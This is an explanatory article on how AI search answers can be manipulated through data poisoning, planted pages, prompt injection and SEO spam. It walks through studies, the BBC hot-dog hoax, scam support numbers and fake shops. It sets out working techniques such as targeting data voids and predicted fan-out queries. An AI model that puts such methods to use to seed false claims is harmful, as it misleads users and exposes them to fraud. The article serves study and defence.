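# Security of LLM-synthesised answers against data poisoning and source manipulation

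## From a list of links to one written answer

An AI search engine, such as ChatGPT search, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, searches the web and returns a single written answer, usually with links to some of the pages it is based on. A large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt, composes this synthesised answer from several sources that the system has fetched. A conventional search engine returns ranked results, an ordered list of links, and users read the pages themselves.

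Google says more than 2 billion people now see AI Overviews. How often one appears depends heavily on what people type. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries submitted to Google in March and April 2026, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found them on 51.5% of a sample of ordinary users' queries in December 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* of 26 October (2026) reported that firms tracking Google for marketers put the share above 80% of searches. These figures come from different sets of queries, so they don't show a trend.

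Someone who plants or alters a source can change what such an answer tells the user, who may never see the source. Source manipulation means shaping a source's content or apparent authority, or the apparent agreement among sources, so that the answer favours the manipulator. There is no sharp line between this and ordinary marketing. Generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI search engines include or cite it, ranges from honest editing to deception.

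### One product question in both systems

A shopper asks, "What is the best star lamp projector for a small room?" (The question comes from the test set that Grossman and colleagues built.)

A conventional search engine has already copied a large part of the web into an index. It ranks the indexed pages against the question and shows perhaps ten links, each with a site name, a title and a snippet, which is a short summary of the page. The shopper can see that one link leads to a manufacturer's shop, another to a magazine's test and another to a forum. She opens a few and gives the shop's praise less weight because the lamp is its own product. A planted page may rank high in this list, but she can still see its site name and the competing results when she decides whether to believe it.

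An AI search engine does more before the user reads anything than one that returns a list of links. Google published a description of its own steps on 24 November 2026, and *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes it at length. People outside Google can influence the input at most of these steps.

**The query.** Loaded wording in the shopper's query can change the answer. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared neutral and conspiratorial searches on the same two topics and found notably different AI summaries (*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*). The model may then add searches of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead the system to also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".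 For the projector, it might look up noise levels or brightness in small bedrooms. Outsiders can guess these extra queries and publish pages to match. Google's guide classes this as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Narrow queries also tend to have fewer good pages to draw on. A question with few reliable pages is called a data void, and a planted page has little competition there.

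In the retrieval step, the system searches an index of pages whose contents many people can change. Site owners control their own pages, and members of the public add user-generated content, such as Reddit comments or Wikipedia edits, to other people's sites. Google's spam policies also cover intruders who use a security flaw to add pages or insert text into existing ones, buyers who repurpose an expired domain, and third parties who place material on a host site because it already ranks well.

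For an AI Overview, Google's systems first check the ranked results for relevance and then pass snippets from them to the model. Whoever writes a page controls the words available for a snippet, but Google chooses which of them reach the model.

The model writes the answer from the web results it has received and links to pages that support it. No outsider intervenes directly at this point, but the people who wrote the retrieved texts still influence the output because their texts are part of the model's input. Search Engine Journal's *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages* reproduces Google's description of two checks made before an answer appears. One withholds answers that could pose safety risks, break Google's policies or lack "reliable consensus". The other compares the answer's claims with web results, data feeds and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of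 facts.

**Display.** Google alone decides which links to show, and where.

### Retrieval by similarity

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant texts from a collection and giving them to an LLM as material for its answer. Google does this with its web index and ranking systems, which use signals such as freshness as well as topic. Many smaller systems, such as an assistant that answers questions from a company's manuals, choose texts mainly by their similarity to the question.

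The usual method turns every text into a vector, a list of numbers, by means of a separate model whose training gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector *q* in the same way and compares it with the vector *d* of each text. A common score is the cosine similarity:

score(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* · *d* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |*q*| is the length of *q*. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. The system keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores, called the top-k, and passes them to the LLM.

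Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a person cannot tell what each one stands for. Suppose a vector has only three, standing roughly for star projectors, small rooms and home cinema. The shopper's question has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). All the vectors below have length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the magazine test that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

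| Text in the collection | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine test of star projectors in small bedrooms | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Forum thread on star projectors | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Advice on furnishing small rooms | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Guide to home cinema projectors | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |

With *k* = 2, the LLM receives the magazine test and the forum thread. Now someone adds a text that discusses only the subject of the question and falsely reports that one brand's rivals overheat. Its vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and its score is 1.00, so the LLM now receives the false text and the magazine test. It no longer receives the forum thread, where owners of the rival lamps might have contradicted the claim.

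This calculation doesn't measure whether a text is true or who wrote it. A large collection offers little protection, because an attacker's text only has to outscore the lowest-ranked text in the top-k. Here that means scoring above 0.80, and a million documents on other subjects do not raise that threshold. In a data void, the threshold is even lower. Anyone who can write to the collection can try this, whether an employee, a supplier whose documents the company stores, or a member of the public if the collection copies a publicly editable site.

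### What changes for an attacker, and what does not

The largest change is that the LLM, rather than the user, now assesses the sources. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, describe the LLM as coming between the user and the retrieved pages and taking over the work of assessing relevance, trustworthiness and context. An attacker who once had to convince a person now has to get a text past a ranking system and a model, and a text that gets through can affect the answers given to everyone who asks a similar question.

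Cues about the source also become harder to see. In ranked results the site name stands beside every item. In a synthesised answer it may sit behind a small icon, or below the text. In November 2026 Search Engine Roundtable reported data on where the first link within the text of an AI Overview falls: it came in the first third of the answer about half the time, down from over 75% a few months earlier. The same month Search Engine Roundtable described a Google test that moved the source icons from the top of the answer to the very bottom. A reader can still follow the links, but fewer seem to reach the pages at all. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. (How much readers trust the answer itself is a separate matter, which experiments have tested directly.)

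A synthesised answer can also take a single sentence from a page, leaving out the design, advertisements and other claims that a reader would see after opening the page from a ranked list. The shopper would read the sentence about overheating lamps in the same tone as the magazine's measurements, without the surroundings that might have made them suspicious. Mitra and colleagues note that harm can follow even when the model copies a passage exactly, because the passage has lost its context.

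Much of the attacker's task remains as it was. The raw material is the same open web, and ranked results have never been clean: Kasianenko and colleagues' conspiratorial searches also brought up ordinary links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. At Google the two systems share an index and ranking systems, though Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. A page must be in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet before an AI Overview can show it. The spam filters are common to both as well. On 15 May 2026 Google amended its policies to state that they cover AI answers, a clarification that added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). (AI Mode is Google's conversational form of search.)

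Google tells website owners in its guide that seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its AI features depend on the same systems that favour good content and block spam. This is Google's claim about its own defences, and it concerns spam, which tends to come in bulk. A single well-placed false page may look nothing like spam.

### Poisoning, injection and honest error

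Retrieval poisoning means planting or altering text that a system will fetch when it answers a question, such as the false text about overheating lamps. The model does not change, and the effect lasts as long as the system keeps retrieving the text. An investigator can often find the text responsible, because it exists somewhere and the answer may link to it.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants text that a model will learn from during training. If the model learns the false claim, it can repeat it in answers for which the system retrieved nothing, so the reader has no link to follow. Deleting the original page does not remove the claim from the model. The attacker can't be sure the attack will work, because the developer may filter the text out or the model may learn little from it, and months can pass before anyone knows. The same false article can both poison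 training data and influence retrieved answers if a crawler collects it for training and a search engine indexes it, which makes the two attacks hard to tell apart from the outside.

Prompt injection is the placing of text in a source so that the LLM treats it as an instruction instead of information. An LLM receives the user's question, the operator's rules and the retrieved pages as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. A poisoned page about projectors makes a false claim that the model may repeat, while an injected instruction is meant to change how the model handles all its sources, including the legitimate ones. Injected text usually arrives through retrieval, so one page can contain both a false claim and an instruction.

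Answers can also go wrong without an attacker. In May 2024, shortly after Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, a user who wanted to stop cheese sliding off pizza could get the advice to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" (The Star, *Glue on pizza?*, 2024). The idea came from an old joke on Reddit. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that some of that month's odd answers came from decade-old comments written as spoofs. In Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, Liz Reid, the company's head of search, attributed the glue advice to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". She attributed another answer, about how many rocks a person should eat, to a data void, meaning that hardly anyone had written seriously on the question. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it.

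In both cases the system found a text that matched the question and repeated it, though neither writer meant to deceive a search engine. An attacker could get a deliberately misleading text repeated in the same way. Google responded by limiting satire and restricting user-generated content in answers where it might mislead, but Fortune (2024) reported in mid-June that the glue answer still sometimes appeared.

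Unintentional errors also make attacks harder to recognise. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, mostly because the claim did not appear in the page text the researchers could retrieve. A false sentence in an answer is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and an investigator needs to find its source and learn who wrote it and why.

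The severity of the danger depends first on how much an attacker needs. A single page or comment might be enough, or the attack might require a network of sites and knowledge of the system's inner workings. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. However, they define success in different ways, and a high rate in a laboratory collection may not carry over to the open web.

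Mitra and colleagues thought users were unlikely to diligently click through and check the sources, but this was a judgement that needs testing in experiments with users.

It is also unclear which defences work. Links let readers trace a claim to its source, but a citation can be accurate even if an attacker planted the page. Checking one source against others helps when the others are independent, but an attacker who controls several sources can make them agree.

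## Which sources reach Google's AI answers and its ranked results

A planted page can affect a synthesised answer only if the system retrieves it. An attacker's options therefore depend on which pages an AI search engine draws on and who can write to them. Researchers have measured this by sending queries and recording the links that come back.

Grossman and colleagues sent the same 11,500 queries to three Google systems on 7 and 8 December 2025: the conventional search page, AI Overviews, and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search switched on. Real people had typed 5,000 of these queries into a search engine. The rest included shopping queries, debate questions, local searches, and factual queries written both as full questions and as keywords. The researchers kept only the first page of ranked results, which receives nearly all clicks. They compared the systems on the 7,439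 queries for which all three returned sources.

### How far the source lists overlap

Jaccard similarity divides the number of pages that two lists share by the number of different pages in the two lists together:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two lists of nine pages that share three contain 15 different pages, so the score is 3/15 = 0.20. The order of the pages makes no difference. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to agreement near the top:

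RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d*−1) × *A_d*

Here *A_d* is the share of the first *d* entries that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs over every depth *d*, starting at 1. Grossman and colleagues set *p* to 0.9, so each depth counts 10% less than the one before it. Both measures run from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical).

| Lists compared | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overview and ranked results | 0.18 | 0.23 |
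| Gemini and ranked results | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Ranked results, same query twice | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AI Overview, same query twice | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The last three rows come from a separate sample of 100 queries. Each system's sources overlapped far more between repeated runs than with the other systems' sources, so randomness does not explain the differences between systems. Each list held about nine pages, so an AI Overview and the ranked results below it typically shared about three. Overlap was lowest for shopping keywords (a Jaccard score of 0.08) and highest for debate questions (0.24). Product questions like the one about the star lamp projector scored 0.12.

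Low overlap does not by itself mean that the sources are bad. Google's and Bing's ranked results had a rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.14, which is lower than the RBO between Google's ranked results and either of Google's AI systems.

The overlap also looks larger when researchers count sites instead of pages, since an AI Overview can cite a different page of the same site. In Xu and colleagues' data, about 70% of the domains that AI Overviews cited also appeared on the first page of results. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that AI Overviews and Google's ranked results shared 68% of their 100 most cited domains, while OpenAI's Search GPT shared only about a quarter with either. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results. A page that ranks well on Google therefore has a fair chance of appearing in the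 AI answer too.

### Changes from one run to the next

Small changes to a query affected the sources in AI Overviews more than those in ranked results. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as writing "what's" for "what is" or adding a question mark. The rank-biased overlap between the source lists before and after the edit, where 1 means identical lists, was 0.49 for AI Overviews and 0.74 for ranked results. Switching from a phone to a desktop computer also changed the sources, but switching between New Jersey and Texas hardly did. When the sources changed, the wording of the answer tended to change too (a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews).

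*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, also found that the displayed sources differed between AI systems and between repeated requests. A planted page may therefore influence some shoppers' answers but not others'. Testing for manipulation requires repeating the query many times, because a single normal-looking answer is weak evidence that there is none.

### Blocked crawlers and the kinds of site cited

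Publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini's training and its sourced answers by blocking a crawler called Google-Extended in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may collect from a site. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and the *New York Times*, that both ranked results and AI Overviews had used for at least 20 queries each but that Gemini never cited. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended.

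Google says the block does not affect AI Overviews, but they were also less likely than ranked results to use sites that had blocked the crawler, even after adjusting for each site's popularity and subject. The data do not show why, and the sites may share some other trait that the analysis missed. If established publishers drop out for any reason, a planted page has fewer good pages to compete with.

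The AI systems were also less likely to place well-known sites near the top of their source lists. The first source came from one of the world's 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ranked results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Government and educational institutions also appeared less often in the AI systems' sources than in ranked results, while AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often.

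Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ranked results do. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had medium or low credibility, against 10.6% in ranked results and 15.0% in Gemini. For trending queries, Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible, averaging 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.611 for first-page results. The two teams used different queries and ratings, and each rating covered only some of the sources. Social media may account for some of the gap, since *Answer Bubbles* found that social platforms supplied 13.4% of the links in ranked results and 8.5% of those in AI Overviews.

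A site's average credibility is a weak guide to its security. Xu and colleagues' scale gives facebook.com a single score of 0.407, regardless of who wrote a given post.

### Who can write to the cited sites

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) asked how hard it would be for an outsider to publish on the sites that AI search engines cite, a difficulty they call the content-injection barrier. They estimated the attack surface, which is the set of places where an attacker could try to get something into a system, by sorting citations into five groups.

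| Group | Sites in it |
|---|---|
| Primary | Official sites of the political party in the question |
| Opponent | Sites of rival parties |
| Low barrier | Platforms where users post freely, and self-owned sites with no editor |
| Medium barrier | News media and other companies |
| High barrier | Universities and governments |

Two LLMs with web search classified each publisher using the page's URL and the domain's registration record, and the researchers decided the cases where the models disagreed.

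In May 2026, a study put questions about party positions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search on. It combined 33 question templates, 13 parties in the United States and Japan, and three user profiles, which gave 3,861 answers across the three models.

Low-barrier sites supplied 12.9% of Gemini's citations on US parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones. For GPT-5 the share was at most 0.1% in both countries, because it mostly cited the parties themselves (67.2% and 83.1%). Claude relied more on medium-barrier sites (59.3% of its US citations). *Answer Bubbles* similarly found that OpenAI's Search GPT took 0.1% of its citations from social platforms. In data from June to September 2026, *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer, against 10.1 for Gemini. An answer that cites more pages has more places that a planted page could fill.

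Mochizuki and Noguchi also conclude that ruling parties have a broader attack surface than opposition parties. In US answers about the ruling party, its own site accounted for only 0.9% of citations from Claude and from Gemini, and 10.3% from GPT-5. This result needs careful interpretation because the US ruling group consists of the Republican Party alone, while the opposition group includes three small parties that newspapers cover much less. Most of Claude's and Gemini's citations in answers about the Republican Party were to medium-barrier sites, which are harder for an outsider to publish on than a forum.

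Personalization made almost no difference. The three profiles described a user with no political knowledge, a well-informed progressive and a well-informed conservative. The researchers measured the effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. User profile had a value of 0.020 in the United States and 0.019 in Japan, compared with 0.328 and 0.250 for the choice of model. The researchers simulated the profiles by adding these descriptions to the model's instructions, so a real account with years of search history might behave differently.

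The five groups suit politics better than shopping. A manufacturer counts as a medium-barrier publisher, although it can publish misleading claims about its own products on its website without anyone's approval. An attacker can also imitate a publisher with a higher barrier. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite the Doppelganger operation, which copied the designs of real news outlets for more than 700 fake sites.

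### Classical search spam against AI search engines

Spammers have spent decades learning to push sites up ranked results by breaking search engines' rules. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested whether the same tricks work on AI search engines. ("Black-hat SEO" is the trade's name for this kind of rule-breaking.)

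They searched Google for 11,800 terms, examined the top 50 results for each and picked out 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam site that had ranked for it. The sites used five techniques, with 200 pairs for each:

- mixing copied legitimate text with illicit advertising
- exploiting a flaw in a reputable site so that it forwards visitors elsewhere
- showing search crawlers a different page from the one visitors see
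- stuffing a page with popular search terms
- building networks of poor sites that link to one another

Chen and colleagues then sent each query three times to nine AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. An attack succeeded if the answer linked to the spam site. They left out AI Overviews because they considered its availability too limited and unstable.

The researchers counted failed attempts at three stages. In 15.7% of cases the system did not search. When it did, the spam site was missing from the retrieved results 98.2% of the time, and when the site was retrieved, the final answer omitted it 85.2% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, about 843 led to a search, 15 got the site retrieved and 2 got it into the answer, which is how the paper arrives at an overall blocking rate of 99.78%.

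The retrieval figure probably overstates the filtering because it counts every site that failed to appear, whatever the reason. The comparison of Google with Bing showed that two search engines often return different pages for the same query even when spam is not involved. All the sites had already succeeded on Google, so a system with another index could miss many of them without recognising any as spam. ChatGPT linked to none of the sites, but it had not searched in 75.8% of cases. The models were also old, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

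Chen and colleagues then set up 450 websites and tried seven techniques designed for AI search engines. Matching a page to the extra searches that the system was likely to write doubled the manipulation rate compared with the baseline, as did dividing the page's text into segments. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against deceptive GEO, cites the study as evidence that manipulation aimed at the answer-writing model works where older spam fails. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) describes it in similar terms. This description slightly oversimplifies the result, because matching a page to the system's own searches exploits the search step and does not require a weakness in the model that writes the answer.

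### From exposure to a successful attack

Mochizuki and Noguchi state that they measured exposure, not attack success, which also requires the model to reflect the planted text in its answer.

Citation shares are only a rough guide to the chance of retrieval. Gemini's 12.9% covers all the low-barrier pages it cited on US parties, whereas an attacker may have a single new page that competes with everything else on those platforms. YouTube was the most cited site in AI Overviews in Xu and colleagues' data, with 5.49% of citations, but that share is very little help in estimating the chances of a single new video. The chance of retrieval also depends on the question, and national parties attract plenty of coverage, so they are far from a data void.

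A retrieved source does not necessarily influence the answer. Mochizuki and Noguchi compared the sentences of each answer with those of its sources and found that low-barrier sources tended to match the answer less closely than the parties' own pages did. (Whether a cited page supports the claim beside it is a separate question of source attribution.) Chen and colleagues counted a link to the spam site as a success, so their success rate does not measure how often an answer repeated a false claim.

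*SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that many laboratory tests of GEO give the model a fixed set of documents without checking whether the altered page would have been retrieved. Li and colleagues put one rewritten page among ten candidates, and on average 50.32% of answers from undefended systems used it as a source. For illustration, if such a page had a 2% chance of reaching the candidates on the open web, about 1% of answers would use it. The rewritten pages also kept the facts of the originals, so the 50.32% does not measure how often the systems accepted false claims.

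A small share of open sites does not guarantee safety either. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues submitted a trending query about who had won. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

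## The BBC's false web page and Google's response

The satirical post about the boxing match got into an AI Overview by accident, but in February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, deliberately published a false page to test whether AI search engines would repeat it. Lily Ray, a consultant on search engine optimization (SEO, getting pages to rank well in search results), had told him that manipulation of AI answers was widespread. Companies were apparently doing it just by publishing articles on their own websites.

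### A ranking of hot-dog eaters

Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot-dog eating, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and put Germain first. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had let him use their names.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the BBC report's account of what followed. Less than 24 hours later, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking when Germain asked about the subject, but Claude, made by Anthropic, did not. Some answers described the article as a possible joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire. For a while afterwards, the systems seemed to take the article more seriously. This was his impression, and he gave no counts. If he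 was right, the models gave weight to a page's description of itself, which any author can easily add.

This was retrieval poisoning, although Schneier's title refers to training data. Developers do not retrain their models overnight, and Germain, as reported by Futurism, said the trick works on questions that the training data does not cover, which lead the system to search the web.

Claude's answer is harder to interpret because it may not have searched the web or found the page, as often happened in Chen and colleagues' spam tests, or the model may have received the page and discounted it. Only discounting the page would show that a model can recognise a hoax.

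Germain's second hoax, an article about invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping, shows more clearly how a planted page appears in an answer. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer typed the subject into Google while Germain listened. The AI Overview brought up his website and described two of the officers, giving their cities and tricks. A reader could therefore have found the source, but the text began by stating that several officers had "gained attention" for hula-hooping, as if this were common knowledge, when the only evidence was Germain's website.

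### Why an empty subject made it easy

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data on search interest in the topic was a flat line. Hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, and hardly anyone had written about them, so Germain had found a data void. Besides making retrieval easy, this meant that no other text contradicted his article once the model had received it. Germain himself expects AI answers to be reliable on a subject such as Plato's main ideas, where a great many sources agree. (Researchers dispute how far such voids also explain political propaganda in AI answers.)

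An attacker can create a void by inventing an event, rather than searching for an existing one. Ray published a blog post about a fictitious update to Google's ranking system, which she said Google had finalised "between slices of leftover pizza". Many people write about Google's real updates, but nobody else had written anything to confirm or deny this one. ChatGPT and Google were soon repeating her story, including the pizza detail, according to the BBC passages in CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI — In Simple Ways — To Spread Misinformation*.

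A competing page does not always help. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand that had its own website and an official FAQ page. Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, also planted an article on the open publishing platform Medium, presented as an investigation of the brand. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on the article over the official page and repeated its false details about the founder and the company's location. One other system never made anything up, but it also never used the official pages, so it did not help users learn about the brand.

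The systems' preference for the Medium article is understandable, since a careful person might also trust an outside investigation more than a company's account of itself. But an anonymous article on an open platform only looks like an outside investigation, and the systems had no evidence of who wrote it.

### What one successful hoax can measure

Germain's test proves that a single page on an obscure site can be enough. It doesn't show how often such a page succeeds, because a rate requires a known number of attempts, including the failures. Suppose that *n* independent attempts all succeed. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, is then

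0.025^(1/*n*)

For one success in one attempt, this gives 2.5%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Three successes in three attempts would raise the lower end only to 29%.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the attempts are a fair sample. Germain chose an absurd subject partly because it would draw attention to the problem, and journalists are more likely to write up a trick that works. The four systems were also asked about the same page, which is not equivalent to testing four different pages.

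At least one imitation failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put herself first in a later contest, but the system she asked still named Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that his claim probably had more sources behind it by then, including his own page, the BBC's report and several blog posts. The BBC's report had repeated the claim while calling it false. On Schneier's blog, a reader posted an answer from Grok that correctly described the article as a deliberate fake. The coverage had filled the gap in information, but different systems gave opposite answers based on it.

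Chen and colleagues found that spam sites almost never got into the answers, but those sites competed on subjects that already had many pages. Germain needed only to get one page indexed on a subject that had no others, so his hoax doesn't necessarily contradict their finding. Researchers have since measured success rates in controlled experiments, where they choose the documents and count every attempt.

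### False product claims and support numbers

Companies use similar methods on topics where a wrong answer could do readers more harm. Harpreet Chatha, an SEO consultant, showed Germain an AI Overviews answer to a request for reviews of a brand of cannabis gummies. The answer drew on the manufacturer's own text, including the claim that the product "is free from side effects". Cannabis gummies have known side effects and can be dangerous with some medicines. Germain also found answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the company had put online, and financial answers that drew on sponsored articles.

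Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first in "something like 44 percent of cases". He did not name the study, so the figure is only a rough indication, but it suggests that the practice is common enough to matter to the shopper with the star lamp projector.

Criminals have gone further by planting telephone numbers. Aurascape, an AI security company, found that scammers had got their own numbers into answers from systems such as Perplexity and AI Overviews, Gizmodo reported. Someone who asks for a company's support line is confidently given a number that connects them to the scammers. Fraudsters had seeded the web with false numbers for conventional search engines long before. In April 2026 the British telecoms operator Virgin Media O2 warned customers about the same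 fraud after finding criminals exploiting both AI tools and search engines to show people false numbers and websites, according to ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 UK Warn AI Tools Directing Customers to Fake Support* (2026).

A telephone number suits this kind of attack because a false one looks just like a real one, whereas the hot-dog ranking at least sounds odd. The victim can also call the number without opening any page. If a company does not publish a support number, the planted one may be the only one available. Tech Edition's *Google’s AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* (2025) describes the case of Alex Rivlin, the owner of a real estate firm, who had looked up the cruise line Royal Caribbean's customer service number through AI Overviews.

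These reports show that the fraud happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Aurascape sells protection against attacks on AI systems, so it gains when companies worry about them. Virgin Media O2 wants customers to call its real support lines.

### Risky shops in answers about 151 brands

A test that appeared in November 2026 does give rates. Podqi, a company with a commercial interest in the problem, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. The brands ranged from small ones to Birkenstock and Lululemon. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, used the name of one that had closed, or sold imitations. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarised the results from a report in The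 Verge.

Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Across the three systems, 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. Landymore does not give the number of answers, but if each system received the same number of questions, about 9% of all answers contained a risky site and about 5% recommended one.

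ChatGPT warned users much more often than the others, in 24% of its answers with risky sites. On the same assumption of equal numbers, it produced about four-fifths of all the warnings, while Perplexity and Gemini together warned in only about 3% of their answers with risky sites. Gemini showed the fewest risky sites, but shoppers who saw one there were unlikely to be warned.

Small brands were more likely to lose their place to a scam site, and questions about regional websites brought up risky sites more often than some other questions did. Both results fit the idea of a data void. Many brands have no separate shop for a given country, so a question about such a shop has no genuine page to match, and an impostor's site may be the closest match.

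Podqi's figures measure how often the answers expose shoppers to risky sites, whether through deliberate manipulation or ordinary retrieval, so they do not show that anyone poisoned the answers. A fake shop exists to take money from visitors, however they arrive, and its owner may never have thought about AI search engines. The system retrieves the site in the ordinary way and fails to recognise the fraud. Aurascape, by contrast, reported that the scammers behind the support numbers had targeted the AI systems themselves. Android Authority reported a similar uncertainty about cloned shops that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found in ChatGPT's shopping results. Some of them imitated Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer that had ceased to exist as an independent business. Researchers suspected "AI poisoning" but had not confirmed it.

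Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower rate. Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. It collected 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links, and found malicious links in 1.7% of the answers, or about 50. This rate and Podqi's figures could both be right. Large banks have well-known official sites that a fraudster must outrank, and Podqi would count a shop that sells imitations as risky even if it was not a phishing site. Netcraft, too, sells protection against the fraud it measures.

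Landymore reports no comparable rate for ranked search results. The same fake shops may appear there too, so Podqi's figures do not show that AI search engines made the danger worse. However, 57% of the AI answers that included a risky site recommended it, whereas an ordinary link carries no recommendation.

### Google's policy and its enforcement

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew of the problem and were working on it. Google also told the BBC that AI Overviews were about as accurate as other search features it had introduced years before. But general accuracy is weak evidence that AI Overviews can resist the kind of manipulation Germain tested. The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* mentions an analysis for the New York Times that found AI Overviews accurate about 91% of the time. A system could reach that figure while getting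 nearly every manipulated question wrong if few people ask those questions.

Google changed the opening line of its spam policies on 15 May 2026. Schwartz gives both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old version defined spam as techniques to deceive users or to manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new version refers to "featuring content prominently" and gives two examples, manipulating rankings and "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

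The BBC returned to the subject later that month. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) presented the new wording as part of a crackdown after the BBC's investigation, but also reported Google's statement that the wording only clarified rules it already enforced. The timing doesn't show whether the BBC prompted the change. If Google is right, the rules were already in force in February, when they failed to keep a 20-minute hoax out of AI Overviews.

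Google enforces the policies with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty Google calls a "manual action". A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Fake support lines clearly fall under the ban on scams, which includes pages that pose as official customer support or give false contact details for a business. The manufacturer's claims about its gummies come close to another example listed under that ban, intentionally false information about a business or service.

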